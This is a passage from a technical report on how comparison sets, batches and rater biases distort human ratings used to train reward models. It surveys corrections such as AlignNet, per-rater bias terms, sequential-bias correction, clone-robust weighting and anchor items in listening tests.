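The developer records the context of each rating, such as its batch, and fits the quality and context terms together. To score new answers, the developer uses the same context value for all of them.

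The two batches from the worked example on range-equalizing bias show how this works. They share the answers of quality 5, 7 and 9, which got ratings 1.4 points lower on average in the second batch. The simplest correction adds 1.4 to every rating in that batch. A more flexible one fits a line to the three shared answers, which also allows for a stretched scale:

corrected rating = 2.32 + 0.64 × rating in the second batch

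| True quality | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 2.0 | 3.0 | – | 4.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Second batch | – | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Second batch plus 1.4 | – | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Second batch, fitted line | – | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Pooling the raw ratings puts the answer of quality 6 below the answer of quality 3. Both corrections restore the right order. Correcting with a line also brings the shared answers close to their first-batch ratings, while correcting with a constant makes the best answers' ratings too high.

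In a pairwise comparison, a context term that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. The term has to take another form, such as a bonus for the first answer on the screen or a multiplier on the gap between the scores.

### Why the batches must overlap

The correction depends on the three shared answers. Without them, the developer would know only that the average rating was 3.0 in the first batch and 2.96 in the second. Perhaps the answers were equally good and the annotators equally strict. Or perhaps the second batch's answers were two points better and its annotators two points stricter:

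(quality + 2) + (context − 2) = quality + context

If every batch has its own answers and its own scale, high ratings in a batch could come from better answers or from a more generous scale. Both explanations predict exactly the same ratings, so more data of the same kind can't separate quality from context. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

One solution is to put some of the same answers in several batches, for example as anchor items. Another is to assign answers to batches at random. The average quality should then be about the same in every batch, so a large difference between average ratings must come from the context. Random assignment balances small batches only roughly. If quality varies by about one point from answer to answer, the average quality of two random batches of 50 will typically differ by 0.2 points by chance.

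Random assignment can't help with data from successive rounds, because the later answers come from a better model. The rounds may still overlap for a reward model, since it scores answers by their features and similar answers can appear in both. But if the newer model also formats its answers differently, the ratings could mean either that annotators dislike the new formatting or that they have become stricter.

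*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone can't reveal the hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, so pairwise choices can't distinguish these two very different populations. An unrecorded context poses the same problem, because half the choices could come from annotators in one situation and half from annotators in another.

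### AlignNet

The most developed version of this method comes from speech research. Pieper and Voran built AlignNet to train one speech-quality model on several listening tests, each with its own range of recordings. If the same recording scores 3.0 in one test and 3.8 in another, an ordinary model can at best predict a score in between, which is wrong for both tests. To address this, AlignNet splits the task into two parts.

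1. A quality estimator takes the recording and produces an intermediate score. It has no information about which test the recording came from.
2. A dataset indicator identifies the test. The network turns this label into a short list of numbers, which it learns during training.
3. A small network called the Aligner takes the intermediate score and the dataset indicator, and predicts the score that listeners in that test would give. It can therefore turn one intermediate score into both 3.0 and 3.8.
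4. For one test, the reference dataset, the Aligner must leave the score unchanged. This gives the intermediate scores a definite meaning, as scores on that test's scale.

The reference dataset fixes the zero point, much as the first batch did in the example above. Pieper and Voran recommend one with trustworthy scores and a wide range of conditions. They first train the quality estimator on this dataset alone, then add the others. They freeze the estimator for the first pass over the combined data, so that the Aligner has to account for the differences between scales. The Aligner has only about 1,100 parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the quality estimator, so it has little capacity to do anything else.

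Pieper and Voran compared AlignNet with three simpler methods on nine smaller datasets and four larger ones. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores across all the datasets in each group.

| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Estimate a shift and a stretch for each dataset | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Train on the reference dataset first, then pool | 0.84 | 0.94 |
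| AlignNet | 0.87 | 0.94 |

AlignNet clearly beat naive pooling, but most of the gain came from training on the reference dataset first, which does not require an Aligner. That step accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 improvement on the smaller datasets and all of the improvement on the larger ones.

AlignNet also had an advantage in this comparison, because it used the dataset label when making predictions. Knowing each dataset's average score would by itself raise the overall correlation. But that can't explain why the correlation also rose within each of the nine smaller datasets. In one set of synthetic and natural voices reading novels, it rose from 0.62 to 0.81.

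The later study *Unseen but not Unknown* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can set the context aside. Pieper and Voran trained three speech-quality models on nine datasets, with and without an Aligner, then tested them on nine others not used in training. The Aligner significantly improved the correlation on eight of the nine new datasets for the small model NISQA, and on five for Wav2Vec, which has 94 million parameters. Removing the differences between scales during training apparently helped these models learn more about speech quality itself.

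The Aligner's benefit depends on the model. MOSNet, the model from the original AlignNet study, did not gain significantly from it on held-out recordings from the training datasets. Pieper and Voran suspect that the new datasets were more varied and that their stricter split between training and test recordings made the task harder.

None of these tests shows that the intermediate scores are correct on the reference scale. AlignNet doesn't need the same recording to appear in two tests, but it does rely on similar-sounding recordings getting similar intermediate scores. If one test contained only phone calls and another only synthetic voices, the estimator could score every phone call one point too high and the Aligner could subtract that point. The predictions would be just as accurate, but comparing a phone call with a synthetic voice on their intermediate scores would give a wrong result.

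A developer could build the same thing for language models, with a reward model as the quality estimator and a batch or round number as the indicator. But the speech datasets contained between 242 and 58,709 recordings each, and one annotator's batch contains far fewer answers, so a separate alignment for each round of data collection is more realistic than one for each batch.

### Subtracting each rater's bias

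A more common correction gives each annotator a term instead of each batch. Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, estimate a listener's bias like this:

bias = average of (own rating − average rating by the others for the same recording)

If a listener rates three recordings 4, 3 and 5, and the other listeners' averages are 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the listener's bias is 0.5. Subtracting it from each rating gives 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5. A second version corrects for listeners who use too much or too little of the scale by fitting a line.

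This removes differences between generous and strict raters, but not an effect they all share. If everyone who rates a narrow batch scores each recording one point lower, no rater differs from the others, so every estimated bias is zero. Pieper and Voran make the same objection, and consider the shared effect of the test's context the larger part of the problem.

Correcting the training ratings made little difference to a trained model. Subtracting bias raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 75.6% to 75.9%, while using a line to fit each rater's scores to the average lowered it slightly, to 75.4%. But rater identities were available for only 8,190 of the training recordings, so this was a weak test. Correcting the test ratings as well seemed to help much more, reducing the typical error with the line method from 0.59 to 0.39 points. Part of this drop may not reflect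 better predictions, because the line method pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, which makes them easier to predict. Akrami and Gamper call their results preliminary.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied a similar correction to language-model feedback from PRISM, where people rated answers from 1 to 100. The method fits a line from a trained reward model's scores to each person's ratings. Because most people gave few ratings, it then pulls each line towards the average line, more strongly when the person's data is less reliable.

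For 1,394 participants, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%. Fitting separate lines without pulling them towards the average reduced it only to 23.7. Some of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information about the answers. That part must come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low ratings.

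The correction left the reward model's accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3%, because it is a line with a positive slope, which can't change the order of two answers. It does change the size of the rewards, which can matter in reinforcement learning. In one of Raj's tests, training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with the corrected reward did not. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point might have had a similar effect.

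A fixed term for each person also assumes that the person doesn't change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that research on annotator bias has focused on stable traits, and that researchers should also look for changes within one person caused by working conditions. If someone rates strong answers in the morning and weak ones in the afternoon, a single bias estimate averages the two sessions and doesn't correct the ratings from either.

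### Correcting for the items seen so far

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, model the context within one session. Their evaluator sees items one at a time and can't revise earlier scores. The score depends on the item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items seen so far:

score = rank so far / (position + 1) + noise

The worst item so far has rank 1. The first item has nothing to be compared with, so it gets 1/2 whatever its quality. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. Wang and Pananjady prove that, without noise, this rule gives the best possible estimate of an item's final percentile if every order is equally likely and the evaluator has no other information. The bias can therefore arise even when evaluators judge carefully.

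They tested parts of the model by showing online workers circles of different sizes. The workers judged where each circle ranked among all the circles they would see, using a ten-step scale from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%.

In the first experiment, 240 workers each rated five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The average scores of large and small circles were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. Workers seem to have avoided extreme scores until they had seen more of the range.

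The second experiment resembles a change of batch. Two groups of 25 workers rated the same five large circles in positions six to ten. The group that had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. The group that had first seen the same large circles gave them 6.78, down from 7.94 the first time.

In the third experiment, 50 workers saw circles of size rank 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, in that order. The last circle was larger than the first, but it followed three bigger ones. Only ten workers rated these two circles in the right order. Of the 25 who correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger, 16 had given ratings that contradicted this. When another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 rated the two in the right order.

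The formula predicts this mistake, and Wang and Pananjady's correction reverses it. For each score, the correction finds the rank among the items seen so far that best explains it, then inserts the item at that rank. The table shows the correction on the third experiment's sequence, with the circles labeled A to E and the scores the formula predicts without noise.

| Circle | Size rank | Rank so far | Score | Order after insertion, smallest first |
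|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | A |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | A, B |
| C | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | A, B, C |
| D | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | A, B, C, D |
| E | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 | A, E, B, C, D |

E's score of 0.33 in fifth position means it is the second-smallest so far, so the method correctly inserts it between A and B. Sorting by the raw scores would put E below A.

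If people follow the formula without noise, the method always recovers the true order. Ranking by raw scores can get a substantial share of the order wrong for some sequences, however long they are. If the noise is at most δ on a scale from 0 to 1 and the items come in random order, the method's average error in rank, as a share of the number of items, is at most a constant times δ. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method improves on raw scores most for early items, because the first item's raw score contains almost no information about its quality.

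Real workers followed the formula less closely. They had expectations about circle sizes before they started, so Wang and Pananjady extended the method by treating these expectations as a number of imaginary earlier items. More imaginary items mean a weaker correction.

| Experiment | Which ranking was closer to the true order? |
|---|---|
| Five circles in every possible order | Raw scores, because the method overcorrected, especially with few imaginary items |
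| Five large circles after five small or large ones | The method with five or ten imaginary items, but not with none |
| The sequence 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 and its swapped version | The method, with various numbers of imaginary items |

The method won in the two experiments whose sequences the researchers had chosen to create a strong bias, and lost in the one that used every order equally often. Many annotation projects shuffle their items, so the experiment it lost is the more relevant one. The method also needs a good value for the number of imaginary items. Wang and Pananjady suggest estimating it from tasks with a known order, or choosing the value that makes two evaluators of the same sequence agree most closely, but they leave the second idea for future work.

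This approach assumes a formula for how context affects the scores, so it doesn't need batches to overlap. If the formula is wrong, the correction can make the scores worse. It probably would for the machine translation ratings, which showed assimilation instead of contrast. Wang and Pananjady recommend their method as an extra check, not as an automatic replacement for the scores. For example, it could flag a job candidate whose corrected rank differs from the raw one.

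### Ranking only the best voices

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for programs that predict listeners' ratings of speech. It tested whether a model can learn from ratings in one context and predict them in another. Seven teams had to rank the top 25% and top 12% of the speech systems to match listeners' ratings from Cooper and Yamagishi's tests, which had narrowed the range of quality. For training, the organisers supplied only the original ratings of all 187 systems, but teams could add other public data.

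One of the teams also checked how well the original human ratings predicted the new ones (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024, *The T05 System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*). The first row of the table has those figures. All the numbers in the table are rank correlations with the narrow tests.

| | Top 25% (46 systems) | Top 12% (23 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original human ratings | 0.68 | 0.70 |
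| Organisers' baseline program | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Five of the teams | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Team T05 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Team T06 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Most programs did poorly on the top 12%, so a program that predicts well over the full range can still predict poorly among the best systems. The same may be true of a reward model that learned from the varied answers of early rounds and now has to compare many good answers from one model.

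Team T06 showed that this failure is avoidable. Huang and colleagues report that the team claimed to have used only the training data provided. Its program combined an ordinary prediction with the ratings of the most similar recordings in that data. If listeners in the narrow tests had preferred quite different voices, a program trained on the original ratings should not have reached a correlation of 0.95. This supports Cooper and Yamagishi's view that the original ratings were too coarse to rank the best systems one by one. But only one team managed this, and with 23 systems even a high correlation is imprecise.

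Team T05 (Baba and colleagues) instead ran its own listening test on the better half of the systems. In a version of the team's program with a dataset indicator like AlignNet's, leaving that test out of the training data lowered the rank correlation for the top 25% from 0.92 to 0.72.

They also changed the indicator at prediction time. With the indicator set to the original, full-range test, the program's predictions for the top 25% were typically off by 0.68 points. With it set to the narrower test for that 25%, the predictions were typically off by 0.21 points. The rank correlation was 0.92 both times. The chosen context changed how high the predicted scores were but had almost no effect on their order.

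### Giving suspicious choices less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* brings a context term into Bradley–Terry training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score gap by a number β:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

This β measures how reliably people choose the better answer, and it has nothing to do with the penalty in reinforcement learning. At 0, choices are random. Developers normally use one value for the whole dataset, but Horter and colleagues set a different one for each comparison:

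β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The developer tunes two parameters, θ and k. β falls to one half when D equals θ, and k determines how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

Suppose three annotators make a biased choice with D = 0.8 and one makes the correct choice with D = 0.2. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer about 1.1 higher, which is ln 3 for the three-to-one vote. With the varying β, the three biased choices have a combined β of only 0.15, against 0.95 for the correct one. The reward model then scores the correct answer roughly 2.5 higher, although most annotators rejected it.

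The researchers simulated biased choices rather than collecting them from people. They took questions designed to provoke known errors, such as believing that "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" is more probable than "a bank teller". For each question they paired the correct answer with a biased one, then labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. For their larger dataset, CogBias, they got the bias estimates from a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types the model consistently got wrong, and reversed its estimates for those.

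| Language model tested on CogBias | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on these data | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

The gap between 1.8% and 67.6% is so large partly because the experiment's design makes the low figure almost inevitable. If three-quarters of the labels favour the wrong answer, a reward model that fits them accurately will favour it too, and reinforcement learning will make the language model produce it nearly every time. Choosing a different fixed β can't help, because it leaves the answers in the same order. When only half the labels were wrong, training with a fixed β reached 47.9% and the new method reached 82.7%.

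The method works about as well as its judge does. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the judge's ability to identify the right answer, and less of it from the human labels.

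It's also unclear whether the method would work on comparison effects. The judge is given the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not what the annotator read beforehand. It could perhaps detect a preference for longer answers, but not that an excellent previous answer raised the annotator's standards. A developer could add the annotator's recent history to the judge's input, though nobody seems to have tried this. Because β is never negative, the method can weaken a biased choice but not reverse it, so if every annotator makes the same biased choice, the reward model still learns the wrong order.

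Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it is paternalistic to let a language model decide which human choices to believe, but say they intervene only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. That defence works for the bank teller problem, where one answer is logically correct. It is weaker for an annotator who marks an answer down after seeing a better one, because the annotator may have learned something.

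### Someone has to choose the context

All these methods except the last produce scores that belong to some context, and someone has to choose which one. AlignNet's scores are on the reference dataset's scale. Baba and colleagues had to set the indicator to a particular listening test. A critic could object that the developer has only replaced the annotators' many contexts with one the developer chose, instead of removing the context.

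This matters most when the context changes which answer people prefer, because the developer's choice of context then determines which answer is preferred. For example, some annotators might rate a brief answer higher when they see each answer alone, but prefer a thorough one when they see both together.

The best reply to the objection is that ordinary training also uses a reference context, though an unstated one. A reward model trained on pooled data learns an average over the contexts in that data. If a developer collects 80% of the ratings in early, wide-range batches and 20% in late, narrow ones, the scores reflect that mixture, and they change if the developer buys more late ratings in the next contract. Nobody chose this average for a reason. If the developer instead states that all scores are on the first round's scale, others can question that choice, and the developer can keep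 the same scale in later rounds.

A stated context can still be the wrong one, and a developer can only choose a context that the data covers well. For example, a model trained without ratings of answers shown alone can't reliably predict such ratings, whatever value its context term takes. If the data covers several contexts, the developer can score the same answers under each, as Baba and colleagues did, and look for pairs whose order changes. For those pairs, the developer has to decide whose situation the score should represent.

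## When is it enough to average over comparison sets?

A developer who doesn't want to choose one context can vary it and average the judgments. If some annotators see an answer after a weak one and others see it after a strong one, the shifts in their judgments should roughly cancel out. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order for this reason. Sequence effects then become independent noise, so the average over several workers stays unbiased. *DARC* (2026), a paper on aligning language models when annotators disagree, similarly shuffles the items separately for each annotator, randomizes which answer is on the left, and assigns several annotators to each item.

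### Noise that shrinks and noise that doesn't

Suppose a rating is the sum of the answer's quality, a shift caused by the comparison set, and the annotator's noise. Typically, the shift is 0.5 points in either direction and the noise is 1 point. The table shows the typical error of the average rating.

| Annotators per answer | Each has a separate random comparison set | All share one comparison set |
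|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Adding annotators reduces both sources of error if they have separate comparison sets, but if they share one, it reduces only the personal noise and the error never falls below 0.5. This is why averaging the ratings of 15 workers removed only a third of the gap in the translation data, where everyone saw the same order.

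Averaging a university student's grades over many courses doesn't remove the effect of grading order, because graders tend to use the same order. Canvas, a popular program for grading assignments, sorts students by surname unless the grader changes the setting. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that work graded later got lower marks. In surname order, students whose surnames begin with A were graded eighth on average, and those with Z fortieth. The Hechinger Report puts the disadvantage for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points out of 100. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet were disadvantaged instead. The cause may be fatigue rather than comparison, but randomizing the order is the remedy for both. Canvas added an option to do this in May 2024, according to KQED.

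Shuffling doesn't remove range-equalizing bias, and neither does adding annotators if all their batches have the same range. If every batch resembled the second one in the earlier worked example, the average rating of the quality-7 answer would approach 2.8, not the 4.0 it got in the first batch. The average would also be biased if all the batches came from one period in which annotators were unusually strict.

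*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that splitting the work among separate groups of raters, each with its own batches, also adds variation specific to each batch, so a reliable comparison needs more annotation. In one analysis of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the statistical model accounted for the separate groups.

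### A system's average and a single answer's score

How much averaging helps depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose 500 answers from one language model are each rated once, each in its own random comparison set. With the numbers above, the error in the model's average rating is only about 0.05 points. But the typical error for a single answer is 1.12 points with one rating, and averaging reduces it to 0.65 with three ratings and 0.50 with five.

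Wang and Pananjady make a similar point about sports, citing evidence that performing one place later raises a figure skater's percentile by about 2% on average. A random order is fair over many competitions, but nothing makes up for an early place within a single competition. Similarly, when an answer is judged only once, nothing makes up for an unfavorable comparison set.

A reward model trains on judgments of single answers, usually one to five per answer. It doesn't need an accurate rating for every answer, because it learns from features that many answers share. If thousands of answers contain bullet points and their ratings shift up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel out in what the model learns about bullet points.

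Averaging over comparison sets doesn't cancel the shifts they cause in ratings if those shifts are related to a feature of the answers. Suppose only the newest language model uses bullet points, and annotators see its answers only in batches of strong answers. Each additional rating is then too low for the same reason, and the reward model learns to undervalue bullet points. Averaging is enough only if the comparison sets differ between annotators and are unrelated to the features of the answers.

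In pairwise data, random shifts also shrink the learned gaps. The bonus for the first answer on the screen shrank them slightly, and larger shifts shrink them more. If the true gap is 0.8 and the context raises or lowers it by 2 equally often, annotators choose the better answer only 59% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.35.

### An average over which alternatives?

As the colour example showed, a reward model's scores can depend on which answers the developer includes, even if context never changes anyone's judgment. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct a case where the choice of answers leads training to favour an answer that people value much less on average than another. The version below gives the values annotators place on three answers as numbers on the Bradley–Terry scale.

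| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of annotators | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5% of annotators | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Annotators choose answer A over answer B 69% of the time. Both usually lose to answer C, but B wins 5.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 4.2%, because a small minority strongly prefers B. If all three are equally common in the data, A gets a higher score than B. If C is more than 28 times as common as each of the others, B gets the higher score.

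C has the highest score in both cases, so this would do little harm if the language model could easily learn to write C. It does harm if the model almost never writes C and the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it that way. Training then mostly changes how often the model writes A or B, and it favors B.

This case requires a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers the language model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when both sets of answers come from the same model. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which approximates maximal lotteries, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the developer samples the pairs. When annotators' values span five points, as they do here, this method achieves at least 39% of the highest average value possible under the same limit on moving away from the original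 model.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one score per answer fits the preferences exactly, Bradley–Terry training recovers the correct preference for every pair that annotators compare, however often they compare it. With enough data, the mix of answers therefore matters only to the extent that the preferences don't fit the model, for example because people disagree.

Averages for whole systems have the same weakness when they are calculated from wins and losses, and randomizing the order of the items doesn't fix it. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena's ranking can be very sensitive to which models are compared with each other, and that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings, which are best known from chess and related to Bradley–Terry, can be distorted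 by redundant entries. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a rating that doesn't change when someone enters a copy of an existing model.

### Adding near-copies

A developer can change the mix of answers being compared without meaning to, because language models often write several versions of the same answer. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that the Borda count, which standard RLHF implicitly uses, is not independent of clones.

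*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models. It defines two answers as approximate clones if they are very close by some distance measure and every annotator values them almost equally. Replacing an adjective in an answer with a synonym would usually produce an approximate clone. For text, the distance could be between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content.

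A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new answer a score within δ of its neighbour's. The definition applies only to data in which every pair's win rate matches the rate in the whole population, because with less data a near-copy may bring useful new judgments.

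Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method fails this test, using a population of three groups:

| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The standard method ranks answers by average win rate, so adding a second copy of C raises B's average, because B usually beats C, and lowers A's, because A loses to C slightly more often than it wins. In the table, an answer compared with itself or its copy counts as a tie.

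| Answers in the data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Two copies of C | 51.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| Two copies of C, sharing one answer's weight | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

The top score moves from A to B, although the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences. The last row corrects this by counting the two copies as one answer. Merging the data would be enough for exact copies, but near-copies need a weight that changes gradually with distance.

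Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight w equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then minimize this loss:

loss = −Σ w(x) w(y) P(x over y) ln sigmoid(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

P(x over y) is the share of comparisons in which x beat y. The last term keeps the scores from growing too large, and λ sets its strength. Without the weights, this is the standard method.

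In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1. The data contains answers at three corners, and then someone adds a near-copy of the answer at (1, 1).

| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the answer it resembles, and only a little comes from the other two. The two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had before the near-copy was added.

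The main theorem is that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. For a given set of answers, adding a new answer close to an existing one changes each score by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the two. The proof assumes that annotators give similar values to similar answers and that the data contains enough comparisons of every pair.

An experiment compared the standard and weighted methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator with different interests. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard method, the topic with the highest average score changed from romance to art when the near-copies were added. With the weighted method, the scores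 stayed roughly the same and romance remained first.

The annotators' interests follow the same pattern as the three groups above, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur with real text, but not how often it does, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. It goes beyond the theorem because each description appeared in only one comparison, as in most real datasets. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers so that each group has many comparisons.

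### What the weights can't correct

The weights correct for how often each kind of answer appears in the data. They can't correct for a shift in an annotator's judgment, because the method assumes that each annotator gives an answer a fixed value. Suppose seeing answers side by side makes people choose a long answer over an equally good short one 62% of the time. Every one of these comparisons has the same bias, so any weighted average of them has it too.

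The developer also still has to choose a mix of alternatives when using the weights. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates what standard training would give if the data covered the whole space of possible answers evenly, so someone has to define that space. In the Paris experiment it was a cube of embeddings, and many points in the cube don't correspond to a sensible description of Paris. Romance also ranked first with a narrower space, but results for other prompts may depend more on which space is chosen. An unusual answer with no close neighbours can also get a large weight, so a few careless judgments of it could have a large effect.

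### When averaging is enough

Averaging over comparison sets should work well if the developer randomly assigns order and batches for each annotator, the batches cover the range of situations the score is meant to represent, and there are enough judgments of answers with similar features. In addition, either one score per answer must fit people's preferences well, or the alternatives in the data must resemble the answers the reward model will later rank.

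A data team can test whether the comparison set still matters:

1. Choose a set of target answers and have annotators judge each one in two settings, for example among answers from older models and among answers from the current one. Assign annotators to the settings at random.
2. Train one reward model on the judgments from each setting, using the same number of judgments and the same training procedure.
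3. For a baseline, mix the two settings, split the mixed data at random into two halves of the same size, and train a reward model on each half.
4. Have all four models rank the same new answers within each prompt, and count how often each pair of models agrees.

Suppose the two baseline models rank 85% of answer pairs the same way. If the models from the two settings agree on 84%, the comparison set has little effect on the ranking, and averaging is probably enough. If they agree on only 72%, the team should look at what the disputed answers have in common, such as length or formatting. It should also compare the sizes of the score gaps if it plans to use reinforcement learning.

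The team can also run a version of this test without collecting new judgments. It removes most of the comparisons that involve one source of answers, such as an old model, and retrains the reward model. It then compares this model with one trained after removing the same number of comparisons at random, so that both have the same amount of training data. This tests whether the scores depend on the mix of alternatives, but not whether the alternatives changed anyone's judgment.

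Agreement between two reward models doesn't prove that either is right. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a related check, training language models against one set of reward models and evaluating them with another, but warns that both sets may fail in the same way. Here, two models could agree perfectly because both settings used the same side-by-side screen and the same unusually strict annotators.

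## Can feedback be collected so that the effects are small?

Averaging can't remove a shift that every annotator shares, but a developer can redesign the task to make the shift smaller, or at least the same for every answer. Most such designs come from audio research and ordinary quality control, and few researchers have tested them on comparison effects in language-model feedback.

### Fixed examples in a listening test

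An anchor item is a fixed example that annotators see among the items they judge, so that a score means the same thing from one batch to the next. The best-known test that uses anchors is MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchors"), which audio engineers use to compare, for example, several compressed versions of a song. The International Telecommunication Union sets out the rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

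The listener hears several versions of one recording, rates each from 0 to 100, and can play the original at any time. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and two anchors, one without the sound above 7 kHz and one without the sound above 3.5 kHz. The second anchor sounds roughly like a phone call. According to AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, the test aims to get absolute numbers as well as a ranking, and the anchors are meant to stabilize the scale.

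Anchors only partly stabilize ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the researchers who recommend anchors against range-equalizing bias also found that MUSHRA scores depend on whether the other versions are mostly good or mostly poor. Zieliński (2015) measured this shift in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* with 120 listeners, 99 of whom passed his reliability checks. He filtered a jazz-rock recording at different frequencies to make two sets of 11 versions. Both sets contained the original, the two anchors and the same three other versions. The remaining five were fairly good in one set and fairly poor in the other. Each listener rated only one set.

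The original stayed near the top of the scale and the 3.5 kHz anchor near the bottom. But the 7 kHz anchor scored 27.3 points higher when most of the versions were poor than when most were good.

Range-frequency theory predicts a shift of about this size. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the 7 kHz anchor's position in the range, R, didn't change. But it ranked above two of the other ten versions in the good set and seven of the ten in the poor set, so its rank, F, rose from 0.2 to 0.7. If range and rank count equally, the judgment rises by 0.25, or 25 points on this scale. Anchors can fix the ends of the range, but a version's rank still depends on the other versions in the set.

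Zieliński had suspected that the bias came from MUSHRA's row of side-by-side sliders, which listeners might spread out because a cluster looks wrong. But when he showed one slider at a time, the bias was about 3.6 points larger. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zieliński tested more than 120 listeners and found that the mix of versions distorted the scale more than the verbal labels along it did. Experience may reduce the bias a little. Two earlier experiments with experienced listeners found maximum shifts of 17 and 22 points, compared with 27 for Zieliński's novices, though he treats this comparison as tentative.

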